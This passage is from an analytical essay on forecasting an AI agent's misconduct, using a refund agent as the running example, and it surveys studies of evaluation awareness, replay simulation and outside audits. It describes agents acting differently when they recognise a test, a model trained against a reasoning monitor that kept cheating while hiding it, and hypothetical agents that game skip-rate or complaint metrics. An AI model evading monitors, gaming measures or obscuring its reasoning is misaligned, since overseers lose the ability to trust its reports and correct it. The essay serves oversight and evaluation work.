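On pairs left out of the fitting, the score had the right sign for 91.2% of the 68 edits, and its ranking of them correlated with the labels at 0.82. A simpler scan for suspicious words got 63.2% right. GPT-5.4, a language model that read the files directly, got them all right, but the formula is cheaper and always gives the same score for the same edit.

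Nobody ran an agent with the altered files, so these figures measure agreement about what the text requires, not how the agent's conduct would change. The persona in Kang's study helped only one of the three models, which is a reason for caution. A firm can use a score like this to decide which edits to test first, but not as a substitute for testing them.

### How much of version A's record to keep

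The firm does not have to choose between trusting version A's record completely and throwing it away. It can count each of A's cases as a fraction of a case. If w is that fraction, the Beta model's forecast for version B becomes

expected rate = (w × A's wrongful refunds + B's wrongful refunds + 1) / (w × A's cases + B's cases + 2)

With w = 0.1, A's 3,000 cases count as 300 and its six wrongful refunds as 0.6. The forecast is (0.6 + 0 + 1) / (300 + 300 + 2), or about 0.27%.

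| Weight on A's cases | Forecast for B | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21% | 0.09% to 0.40% |
| 0.1 | 0.27% | 0.02% to 0.81% |
| 0 | 0.33% | 0.01% to 1.2% |

The three forecasts are close together, but their ranges differ more. At full weight, the firm could be fairly confident that B's rate is below 0.4%. At one tenth weight, it has to allow for a rate of up to 0.8%. The forecast rises as the weight falls only because the uniform prior then has more influence.

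The weight should depend on how much the rate tends to change between versions. Let p be the old rate, N the number of old cases, and t the typical change in the rate from one version to the next. The old record is then worth roughly this many fresh cases:

equivalent cases = 1 / (1/N + t²/p)

The first term is the uncertainty about the old version's rate, and the second is the uncertainty about the change. With p = 0.2% and N = 3,000, a typical change of 0.1 percentage points makes A's record worth 1,200 of B's cases, a weight of 0.4. A typical change of 0.2 points makes it worth about 430, a weight of 0.14. A weight of one tenth therefore implies a typical change of nearly 0.25 points, which is more than A's entire error rate. The approximation is rough when the change is that large, because a rate cannot fall below zero. Beyond a certain size, adding cases to the old record makes little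 difference. If the typical change is 0.2 points, even a million of A's cases would be worth only about 500 of B's.

The best evidence for the typical change is a history of earlier updates, measured on the outcome the firm wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues had such data on changes within and between OpenAI's deployments. The refund firm has seen only one update, so it has to rely on other evidence. It can run both versions several times on the same saved requests, including some that put the agent under pressure, and check whether the two versions differ by more than repeated runs of the same version do. The old version's record also deserves more weight after a spelling correction in the prompt than after a change of model, unless tests show otherwise.

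For version B, the most useful substitute is the skip rate, which doubled. If the rate of wrongful refunds typically changed by the same proportion, the change would be 0.2 points and the weight about one seventh, which gives a forecast of 0.25%. But this method uses the skip rate only to decide how far to distrust A's record, and ignores the fact that skips became more common.

The firm can avoid that by weighting parts of the record differently. It has 300 new cases that show how often B skips the check, so it has little need for A's skip rate. It knows almost nothing about how often B's skips lead to a wrongful refund, so it has to rely on A's record for that. The earlier pooled forecast gave A's skips full weight, which is justified if B skips the check for the same kinds of customer. The firm can find out by comparing B's 24 traces with A's 120.

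## What happens when the agent or its developer can shape the evidence

Comparing B's 24 skipped checks with A's 120 makes sense only if the traces show how each version normally works, and they may not if someone gains from a good result. The agent may act differently when it recognizes a test. The developer wants to sell the agent and often decides which version and which results the firm sees. Reviewers may also have something to gain, which is a different problem from the ordinary reluctance to complain that inflates ratings.

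An agent can usually distort traces more easily than outcomes. If it sends $989.70 to the wrong card, the firm's bank statement will show the payment, whatever the agent wrote. Logs and stated reasoning are weaker evidence if the agent can influence them. A developer may find the track record easier to distort, because the developer can sell the same agent under a new name without its bad record.

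### Cheap new names

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models many players who meet at random and can each cooperate or cheat. Anyone can freely start again under a new name. If players treated newcomers as well as they treated established players, a cheat could keep the gain, change names and lose nothing, so the prospect of a bad record would deter nobody.

Players therefore have to treat a blank record worse than a good one. Under this arrangement, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying dues", newcomers, including honest ones, put up with poor treatment until they have a good record. Friedman and Resnick proved that if players have limited lifetimes and occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than this one.

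Distrust of newcomers can also accurately reflect how likely they are to cheat. Suppose 98 of every 100 operators are honest and keep a name for 50 months, while the other two cheat and change names every month. Each month then brings about two new honest names (98/50 = 1.96) and two dishonest ones, so about half of all new names belong to cheats, even though cheats are only 2% of operators.

On the rating platform Cairn, an agent whose score has fallen to 0.3 can return to the newcomer's score of 0.5 by registering again. Users can protect themselves by requiring a minimum confidence, but this also excludes honest newcomers.

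Friedman and Resnick discussed two ways to address the problem. One is an entry fee, which makes new names expensive but also keeps out honest people who expect to earn little. The other is to have a trusted body give each person one free name that nobody can replace. For AI agents, that name would have to belong to the person or company responsible, because an operator can start as many agents as it likes.

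A new name doesn't change how an agent behaves, though. Wang and colleagues could usually identify a model from six short coding tasks, so a firm could compare a supposedly new agent with the ones it has already rejected.

### Honest on small jobs

Dues deter cheating only if they cost more than the cheat gains. Suppose an operator's agent earns $10 a job once it has a good record, but nothing on its first 50 jobs, because clients won't pay a newcomer. Starting again under a new name costs 50 × $10 = $500. If a client trusts the agent with $400, stealing it doesn't pay. If a client trusts it with $2,000, the operator comes out $1,500 ahead by taking the money and starting again. Ignoring interest, cheating pays when

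amount at stake > chance of getting caught × jobs needed to rebuild the record × income lost per job

If clients catch only half of all thefts, the expected cost of stealing falls to $250, and even the $400 is worth stealing. To protect $2,000 at that rate of detection, clients would have to make newcomers work 400 jobs for nothing.

An operator who plans to cheat on a large job benefits from doing small jobs well first. After 500 honest jobs worth $20 each, the Beta model gives a 1/502 chance of failure on the next job, or about 0.2%. If the next job is the $2,000 one the operator plans to cheat on, the real chance is 100%. Reading the traces of the small jobs wouldn't help, because they would look the same as an honest agent's. The client could instead count only jobs of similar value, or keep each job's value below the amount the operator would lose by cheating.

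The refund agent could fail in the same way without any plan, for example if it checks identities only for refunds below $2,000.

### Tests that look like tests

Evaluation awareness creates a similar problem, except that the agent's conduct depends on whether it thinks someone is testing it. In July 2026, Williams and colleagues published three measurements of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. For the first, a separate copy of the model read each finished run and judged whether it was a test or real use. For the second, a monitor searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test (a test for misconduct such as scheming or cheating). The third was a count of "metagaming", or reasoning about the oversight process.

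| Measurement | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector judged the run to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model wrote that it was in an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Model reasoned about oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The traditional tests included mathematics and coding problems as well as tests for misconduct. The detector relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of its mistakes on real conversations seem to have involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with homework.

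When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations with the model, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. The detector therefore flagged at most about 14% of the replays as tests.

Suppose an agent is as good as the detector at spotting tests, breaks a rule in 10% of the cases it thinks are real, and never breaks it otherwise. It would mistake at most 1.1% of traditional tests for real use, so its violation rate in those tests would be at most 0.11%. The rate would be about 9.5% in real use and at least 8.6% in replays, which is close enough to the real-use rate for most purposes.

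GPT-5.2 may be very different from this agent. The detector's results show that the model can recognize a test when asked, but not that it considers the question while it works. It mentioned being tested in at most about a quarter of the runs in either group of alignment tests, although it may have noticed more often than it said so. Even a model that notices a test may not change its behavior.

There is some evidence that thoughts about testing or oversight affect behavior. A monitor judged that they influenced the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replays. But this judgement relies on the model's written reasoning, which misled investigators in the case of Mythos 5. A better experiment would change only the signs that the task is a test and compare what the model does. Santos-Grueiro's small Llama model did respond to such signs, but only after he had trained it to.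 Recognizing a test could also make an agent behave worse, since it may take risks that it would avoid with a real customer if it thinks nothing in the test is real.

Agents that use tools are harder to test realistically, because a replay also has to reproduce what the tools return. Williams and colleagues studied this using about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI's own staff. One language model simulated the tools' responses, and a second tried to tell the real ending of a session from a simulated one. With a basic simulator, the second model mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

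The refund firm would also need to reconstruct each customer's account as it stood on the day of the request. If an order already shows as refunded when the customer asks for the refund, version B may behave differently just because the case makes no sense.

### Training against the measure

A measure can also stop predicting well when a developer uses it to choose or train an agent. The simplest example involves no training. Suppose a developer has ten candidate versions, each with a true error rate of 1%, and tries each on 300 cases. Any one version has about a 5% chance of a clean record, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the developer shows the firm only a version with a clean record, the firm will be too confident in it. The firm needs to know how many versions the developer tried, or test the chosen one again on new cases.

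Training has a stronger effect because it changes the agent to suit the measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated this for scores on finished answers in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large model's scores in place of human judgement, and trained smaller models to imitate them. They then optimized answers to get high scores from the smaller models. The large model's scores rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising. When the researchers simply picked the best of many answers, the improvement in the large model's score was roughly

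improvement = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the original model would normally write, and α and β are constants. The improvement is greatest at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β, beyond which further selection makes the answers worse than at the start.

Scores based on traces have the same weakness. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model during training when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning. The monitor therefore found fewer signs of cheating, and its results became a much less reliable guide to what the model was doing.

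Suppose the developer trains a version C of the refund agent to skip fewer identity checks, and its skip rate falls to 0.5%. If the firm assumes that 5% of skips lead to a wrongful refund, as they did for version A, it would forecast wrongful refunds in 0.025% of cases. But C might also look up the customer and then ignore a mismatch in another 3.5% of cases. If that is as dangerous as skipping the check, the true rate is (0.5% + 3.5%) × 5% = 0.2%, which is eight times the forecast and no better than A's.

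Training on outcomes could make the evidence just as misleading. If the developer rewards the agent for avoiding complaints, it may learn to approve every refund request, and its complaint record will improve while the firm loses more money.

A measure can stay useful after an agent is trained against it. C might really have learned to check identities, and then both the skip rate and the losses would fall. The firm can find out by comparing skips with audited refunds again, instead of assuming that A's 5% still applies. It can also withhold some measurements from the developer.

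Outsiders have the same difficulty with the tests that AI companies publish. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the companies' alignment benchmarks.

### Misconduct that the record leaves out

The company that made a model holds most of the evidence about the model's misconduct. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would track, investigate and disclose such cases, and came with six reports from the previous six months. Reports like these are useful examples, but counting them is a poor way to compare companies, because a company that searches carefully will find more misconduct than one that hardly looks.

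In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, proposed assessing risk in two parts. The assessor first surveys observed misconduct, then assesses whether that record understates the worst risks. The survey is a track record of incidents, although people may have found many of them by reading traces. The second part is necessary because a model may have had few opportunities to do serious harm, or may have behaved well because it recognized a test.

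The refund firm could do the same. It would first list version A's six wrongful refunds and both versions' skipped checks, then look for kinds of cases that the list barely covers. Suppose only ten of A's 3,000 cases involved more than $2,000, and all ten went well. The firm could learn almost nothing about such refunds from A's overall error rate of 0.2%, and the ten successes would only put a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%, on the error rate for them.

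While METR's proposal starts from incidents, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on December 3, starts from methods. It covers three approaches and discusses what each can reveal and where it falls short:

- Fixed tests measure known risks. Their results may not hold outside the test, and the model may recognize that it is being tested.
- Monitoring covers training, use inside the company and deployment simulation. It can find misconduct in realistic work, but only in situations that have come up.
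- Adversarial auditing deliberately puts the model under stress. It can uncover conduct that ordinary work has not yet brought out, but the rate at which auditors provoke misconduct is not the rate at which customers will meet it.

Fixed tests and monitoring mainly contribute to METR's survey, and auditing helps with the second part. But an assessor also has to ask whether these methods could all miss the same thing. Williams and colleagues point out that graders often can't detect deception unless a model's reasoning reveals its intent. They think relying on the reasoning generally works today, but warn that future models may leave out important steps or learn to hide their intent. If so, tests and monitors that rely on the reasoning could fail together, so their agreement would offer little reassurance.

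Their results do not show how serious this would be. They replayed public conversations and graded the responses with and without access to the model's reasoning. Without that access, the average error in forecasting misaligned conduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.115).

Whether outsiders can carry out such an assessment depends on what the developer lets them see and publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. In the same month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company said it can't publish all its evidence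 because some is commercially sensitive and some could help malicious actors.

The terms were better for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out in November. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose the removals and say whether any findings depended heavily on the missing information. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, which readers might not have learned from Anthropic.

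Outsiders are also starting to check developers' tests. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week project in which its staff would work at OpenAI to examine how well the company's evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended work).

Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Other scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they could judge its conclusions for themselves and notice if it was too friendly to the company.

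### Evidence beyond the agent's reach

Someone who relies on past conduct can reply that much of the evidence comes from situations where the agent had no reason to expect scrutiny. The firm may have logged version A's work long before anyone thought of counting skipped checks. Similarly, the eBay messages that Masterov and colleagues searched came from buyers trying to sort out a purchase, not rate a seller. Other evidence comes from sources the agent can't alter, such as bank statements or an audit of randomly chosen refunds. If the firm picks the cases after the agent has finished them, the agent can't save its best work for the audit.

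Even conduct under scrutiny can be informative. The American drivers were more careful while the device was in the car, but their scores still predicted their later insurance claims. A firm can rank agents in the same way unless some of them respond to scrutiny much more than others.

This kind of evidence can lose its value once people act on it. If the firm tells suppliers it will choose the agent with the lowest skip rate, those suppliers have a reason to train for a low skip rate, and the next version's traces will deserve less trust than B's.

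A result also deserves more scrutiny when it favors a party that could have influenced it. A developer that wanted version B to look careful is unlikely to have arranged for it to skip 24 identity checks, so the firm has little reason to suspect that anyone staged the skips. But B's record of no wrongful refunds favors the developer, so the firm should check that record against its own accounts.

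## Studies that compare the forecasts directly

The refund firm can forecast version B's rate of wrongful refunds by assuming it will match version A's 0.2%, or it can use B's own skip rate, which gives a forecast of 0.4%. OpenAI had a similar choice when it released GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It could expect each kind of misconduct to be as common as with the previous model, GPT-5.2, or it could measure the new model. Williams and colleagues made both forecasts and compared them with what GPT-5.4 went on to do.

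### Replaying conversations with GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues drew user messages at random from real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. An older model, GPT-5 Thinking, then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misconduct. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing facts or misstating what a tool returned. The share of replies with each kind of misconduct became the forecast. After GPT-5.4's release, GPT-5 Thinking graded its real replies using the same instructions.

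The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. It excludes ChatGPT's enterprise customers, software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files, so its forecasts don't apply to those uses.

The researchers registered their forecasts on March 6, before the release. They then made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They therefore made the final forecasts without knowing the outcome, but not entirely in advance.

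After looking, they corrected two mistakes. In one, they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, which made simulation look better than it was compared with the old rates.

### Old rates did about as well overall

The table gives six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misconduct | GPT-5.2's rate | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate | Closer forecast |
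|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Simulation |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Simulation |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | Old rate |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | Old rate |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | Old rate |

Simulation had a lower log loss than the old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. To test the difference, Williams and colleagues assumed that neither method was better, so each category's result was equally likely to have gone the other way. They checked every combination of reversed results, about a million. In 66% of them, simulation did at least as well on average as it actually had (p = 0.66), so the study gives no evidence that simulation beat the old rates overall.

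A few common kinds of misconduct largely determine that average. Simulation fell furthest behind on invented facts, but its lead on tool results was almost as large. It would have had the lower total loss if invented facts were excluded, and would have been much further behind if tool results were excluded.

Simulation did better where conduct had changed. It gave the closer forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine.

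This comparison is less favorable to simulation than it looks, because the old rate is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category that changed that much, and by less in all the others. Before release, a developer also can't know which rates will change, only where simulation forecasts a change. In six categories, simulation's forecast differed from the old rate by a factor of about two or more. The forecast was closer than the old rate to the actual rate in three of these categories and further away in the other three.

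An old rate also does not predict whether conduct will get better or worse. To see how well other methods predict this, Williams and colleagues compared simulation with OpenAI's hard test prompts, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, 13 rates of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts for seven (54%). When the researchers included all 20 categories, simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of such changes.

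Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to those prompts, so the tests showed no change, even though the real rate changed by factors of 18, 2.5 and 5.6. Hard prompts can reveal serious failures, but when every model passes them, they can't show whether a rare failure is becoming more or less common.

### Where the errors came from

Simulation predicted the direction of change between models better than the rates themselves, partly because comparing two simulated rates cancels out any error that affects both models equally. For hate, the simulated rates were 14.3 for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 17.8 and 39.0. Both simulated rates were too low, but the predicted increase was correct.

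To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. This kept the model and the users the same as in real use, so any gap beyond chance had to come from the replay software. They also compared these replays with GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2's conversations, which showed how much the change in conversations mattered.

The replay software caused the largest errors. The worst was in the forecast for using the browser as a calculator, which was off by a factor of 21. With perfect replay software, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that produced the replays and the software behind the live service. They have since fixed it, but they will need forecasts for a later release to measure how much that helps.

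The old rates also had a problem, because the rate of misconduct can change while the same model is in service. For the typical category, rates varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. For the quarter of categories with the largest variation, the change of model made more difference.

OpenAI also edited the models' standing instructions during these periods, and the study can't separate the effect of those edits from the effect of changes in what users asked. Either way, a rate calculated from past conversations depends on which weeks the forecaster counts. GPT-5.2's conversations ended on January 31, and the measurements of GPT-5.4 began on March 12. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, and the same reasoning supports giving old cases less weight in a track record.

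Simulation can reveal kinds of misconduct that nobody has yet noticed, for which a track record has no rate. Comparisons of known rates cannot measure this advantage. When the researchers searched simulated replies from GPT-5.1, they found the calculator habit, which was new with that model. They searched after the release but used only evidence that OpenAI could have had beforehand. This is a single success with a fairly common habit, so it is little evidence of whether simulation can reveal rarer ones.

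### A contest between old and new measurements

Graders produced both the old and the new rates by reading the models' replies, and in some categories their reasoning as well, so neither set of rates was based on task outcomes. The study compares a predecessor's total rates of misconduct with fresh measurements of the new model. This is relevant to whether the current version should be tested afresh, but it provides little evidence about whether outcomes or decisions are better predictors.

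Most of the evidence concerns single replies in a chat, whereas an agent may take hundreds of actions in one run. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues published forecasts of how GPT-5.5 would behave, but they did not publish later rates to check the forecasts against.

A firm without recent logs can expect weaker forecasts. When the researchers replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private ones. Using the public conversations, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

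A developer can also combine the two forecasts by multiplying the old real rate by the proportional change in the simulated rate. For hate, this gives 17.8 × 25.1/14.3 = 31, which is closer to the actual 39.0 than either forecast alone. Across the nine categories of harmful content for which both simulated rates are public, the combined forecast for GPT-5.4 is wrong by a factor of 1.39 on average, compared with 1.48 for simulation alone and 1.65 for the old rates alone. However, the combined forecast is more accurate than simulation in only four of the nine categories, and this calculation uses results that are already known, so it is an idea to test on the next release.

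### How much a second predictor adds

The gain from combining two predictors depends on how much they overlap. Let r₁ and r₂ be their correlations with later conduct, and r₁₂ their correlation with each other. The best weighted combination of the two has a correlation with later conduct of

R = √[(r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)]

Suppose that track records correlate with later conduct at 0.40 and a score from traces at 0.30.

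| Correlation between the two predictors | Correlation of the combination with later conduct |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 |

If the score from traces correlates with the track record at 0.75, it adds nothing, because the track record already contains all its useful information. A score that predicts later conduct better can add less than a weaker one if it overlaps more with the track record. For example, if a score correlated at 0.38 with later conduct and at 0.9 with the track record, combining it with the track record would give a correlation with later conduct of only 0.403.

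The formula assumes that the forecaster knows the three correlations exactly. In a small sample, almost any extra predictor appears to help. With 20 agents, adding a column of random numbers to the track record would increase R² (the share of variation accounted for) by about 0.047 on average, more than three times the real gain of 0.013 when the predictors correlate at 0.5. Researchers therefore need to test the weights on new agents.

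Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, measured incremental validity for coding agents that wrote tests to expose known bugs. At the end of a run, an evaluator could see whether the new test ran, whether it failed on the faulty code, and the run's cost. The researchers used this information to forecast a hidden result, which was whether the test would pass once the real fix was in place and still fail after an unrelated change to the code. Only 208 of 1,255 runs produced a test that did both.

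Forecasts based on the visible result and the cost had an AUC of 0.826. AUC is the same measure as the AUROC in Mehta's study, and guessing scores 0.5. Adding trace scores from Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized language model, raised the AUC to 0.876. Scores from four smaller versions of the model made no clear difference.

The gain came mostly from the weakest agent's runs, where it was 0.110. For the two stronger agents, it was 0.020 and 0.012, and either figure could be due to chance. A trace can add more when the visible result and cost are less informative, and they were much less informative for the weakest agent, with an AUC of 0.652, compared with 0.862 and 0.836 for the others.

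Yan and colleagues conclude that eight simple counts, such as how many files the agent read, could supply most of the judge's contribution, but their figures don't support this well. Adding the counts to the visible result and cost raised the AUC only from 0.826 to 0.827. Adding the judge's score as well raised it to 0.847, but the result, cost and judge's score reached 0.876 without the counts. The counts therefore seem to have made the combined forecast worse instead of replacing the judge.

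The judge's score and the forecast from visible results had a correlation of 0.136, close to the top row of the table above. The researchers also generated artificial scores that were as accurate as the judge's but overlapped more with the visible results. Their method detected the gain in all 30 trials at a correlation of 0.136, in 18 at 0.366, and in none at 0.613. A study may therefore find no gain from traces simply because the two kinds of evidence overlap.

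The hidden result came from the same run, so the experiment tested whether traces reveal more about finished work, not whether they predict the next run.

### Forecasting a full score from twenty tasks

*Beyond Outcomes* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) forecast an agent's score on a full benchmark from its runs on 20 of the tasks, using a method fitted to other agents. One forecast used only the outcomes of those runs, and another used six measurements from their traces and no outcomes. The measurements included the number of steps, the share of failed tool calls and how often the agent checked its work. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

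| Benchmark | Traces only | Outcomes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software tools) | 6.9 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 14.5 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 50.1 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 10.4 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| APEX-Agents (professional work) | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

Outcomes alone predicted much better than traces alone, and adding traces to outcomes reduced the error by between 4% and 12%. The error of 50.1 points is so large that the fitted formula probably failed on that benchmark, so we can learn little about traces from it.

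The comparison also favors outcomes because the score to be forecast is itself an average of outcomes, including those on the 20 tasks the forecaster has already seen. On Terminal-Bench 2, that is 20 of only 89 tasks. The traces might have done better if the target had been how often the agent would break a rule.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports a less favorable result for traces. It left out each of six models in turn and forecast that model's success from its benchmark score and the task's difficulty. Adding measures of ability derived from trajectories did not reliably improve the forecasts, though six models are too few to rule out a useful gain.

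### One score or separate records

The usefulness of the same evidence can also depend on its form. In *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which a user's agent chooses among 100 websites by reading the profiles they write about themselves. Ten of the websites kept rewriting their profiles to attract more visits. The platform recorded which websites' documents ended up in the final answers.

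The researchers reduced each website's history to one score, using Jøsang and Ismail's Beta formula and counting only earlier requests related to the current one. They then reordered the candidate websites by this score alone. Selection quality fell by 2.24 points on a scale of 0 to 100 (95% interval 0.79 to 3.74). When they repeated the test in a market where the platform had already shown the user's agent examples of relevant past work and withdrawn some websites that kept failing to deliver, quality fell by 3.68 points (interval 2.25 to 5.17).

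Guo, Xu and colleagues conclude that a single score loses information needed to match websites to requests. That is plausible, since a newspaper may be an excellent source on protests in Cuba and useless on how fjords form. But the score replaced the agent's reading of the profiles instead of adding to it. In the market with the 2.24-point fall, the agent had seen no history, so the result shows that its reading of the profiles was better than the score, but not how much information the researchers lost by summarizing the history.

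A separate set of 30-day simulations is more informative. Selection quality was 51.0 when the agent saw only profiles. It rose to 52.2 when the agent also read records of related requests, but fell to 46.1 when it read a long list of past requests of every kind. Individual records helped only when the researchers had first picked out the relevant ones. All of these records concern outcomes, so the experiment compares summary profiles with individual records but does not compare outcomes with decisions.

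### Forecasting from a single run

Levy and colleagues trained a copy of a reasoning model to make forecasts from a single run of that model, consisting of a question, some reasoning and an answer. The copy forecast how likely the model was to give the same answer again, and how much removing each part of the question would change the answer. The researchers found the true values by running the model ten times on each question and ten times on each shortened version. The questions were mathematical word problems, factual claims and logic puzzles.

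They compared the trained copy with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were given the same runs but no special training. They also tried simple internal signals, such as the probability the model had assigned to its own answer. The table shows how closely each method's ranking of the cases matched the true ranking when the target was Qwen3.5-2B, a small model.

| Method | Same answer again | Effect of removing part of the question |
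|---|---|---|
| Trained copy | 0.740 | 0.653 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.267 | 0.522 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.224 | 0.417 |
| Internal signal | 0.206 | 0.016 |

The trained copy was the most accurate on both forecasts and used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power that the two large readers used. A firm that uses a general-purpose model to read its agent's traces may therefore miss much of what could be predicted from those traces.

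Levy and colleagues also trained copies of a second model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, without showing them the reasoning, to test how much the trace adds to the question and the final answer. The correlation fell from 0.568 to 0.316 for repeated answers, and from 0.723 to 0.714 for the effect of removing part of the question. The researchers call both losses substantial, but the second is tiny. How much a trace adds can depend on what the forecaster is predicting, even for the same model and runs.

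The copies did not transfer well to new kinds of question. When the researchers trained a copy on two of the three kinds and tested it on the third, its correlation for repeated answers was between 0.005 and 0.242. Training it on the new questions for up to about 600 more steps raised this to between 0.193 and 0.539. So the refund firm would need many repeated runs on its own kind of work. It would also be going beyond the evidence, because the study covered small models answering single questions and did not test misconduct or tool use.

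### The missing experiment

None of these studies made separate forecasts from the same agents' outcomes and traces, then checked both against what the agents did later. *Multi-Dimensional Behavioral Evaluation of Agentic Stock Prediction Systems* (2026) has part of this design. A language model scored a trading system's decisions, and the overall score correlated at 0.72 with risk-adjusted returns over the next 20 days. To find out what the scores add to the system's track record, a researcher would also have to forecast those returns from its earlier returns.

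A full experiment would follow many agents in real use. For each case in a first period, researchers would audit the outcome and keep the complete trace. They would then register four forecasts for a second period: one based on the overall base rate, one on the outcomes, one on the traces, and one on both outcomes and traces. Independent auditors would determine what had happened, so that a grader's mistakes could not affect both the forecast and the result.

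Some agents should stay the same between the two periods, some should receive an update, and some should move to different customers, because which forecast is better may vary among these groups. The two forecasts should also have equal budgets. If reading the traces costs as much as auditing another thousand cases, the forecast from outcomes should include those extra cases.

The experiment would need more agents than most firms run. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain from a second predictor, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers need roughly

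number of agents ≈ 7.85 × (1 − R²) / (R² − r₁²)

A study would need about 90 agents if traces raise the correlation from 0.40 to 0.48, and about 490 if they raise it only to 0.42. These have to be different agents, not copies of one version.

The refund firm can run a much smaller test of its own while a person still reviews version B's refunds. It can write down both forecasts for the next 3,000 cases, then count the wrongful refunds that B attempts. Version A's old rate implies six, and B's skip rate implies 12. The forecast from the old rate will have the lower log loss if the firm counts eight or fewer, and the forecast from skipped checks will if it counts nine or more. If one of the two forecasts is correct, it will have the lower log loss about 85% of the time. The result would apply to only one update of one agent, but the firm could repeat the test with version C.
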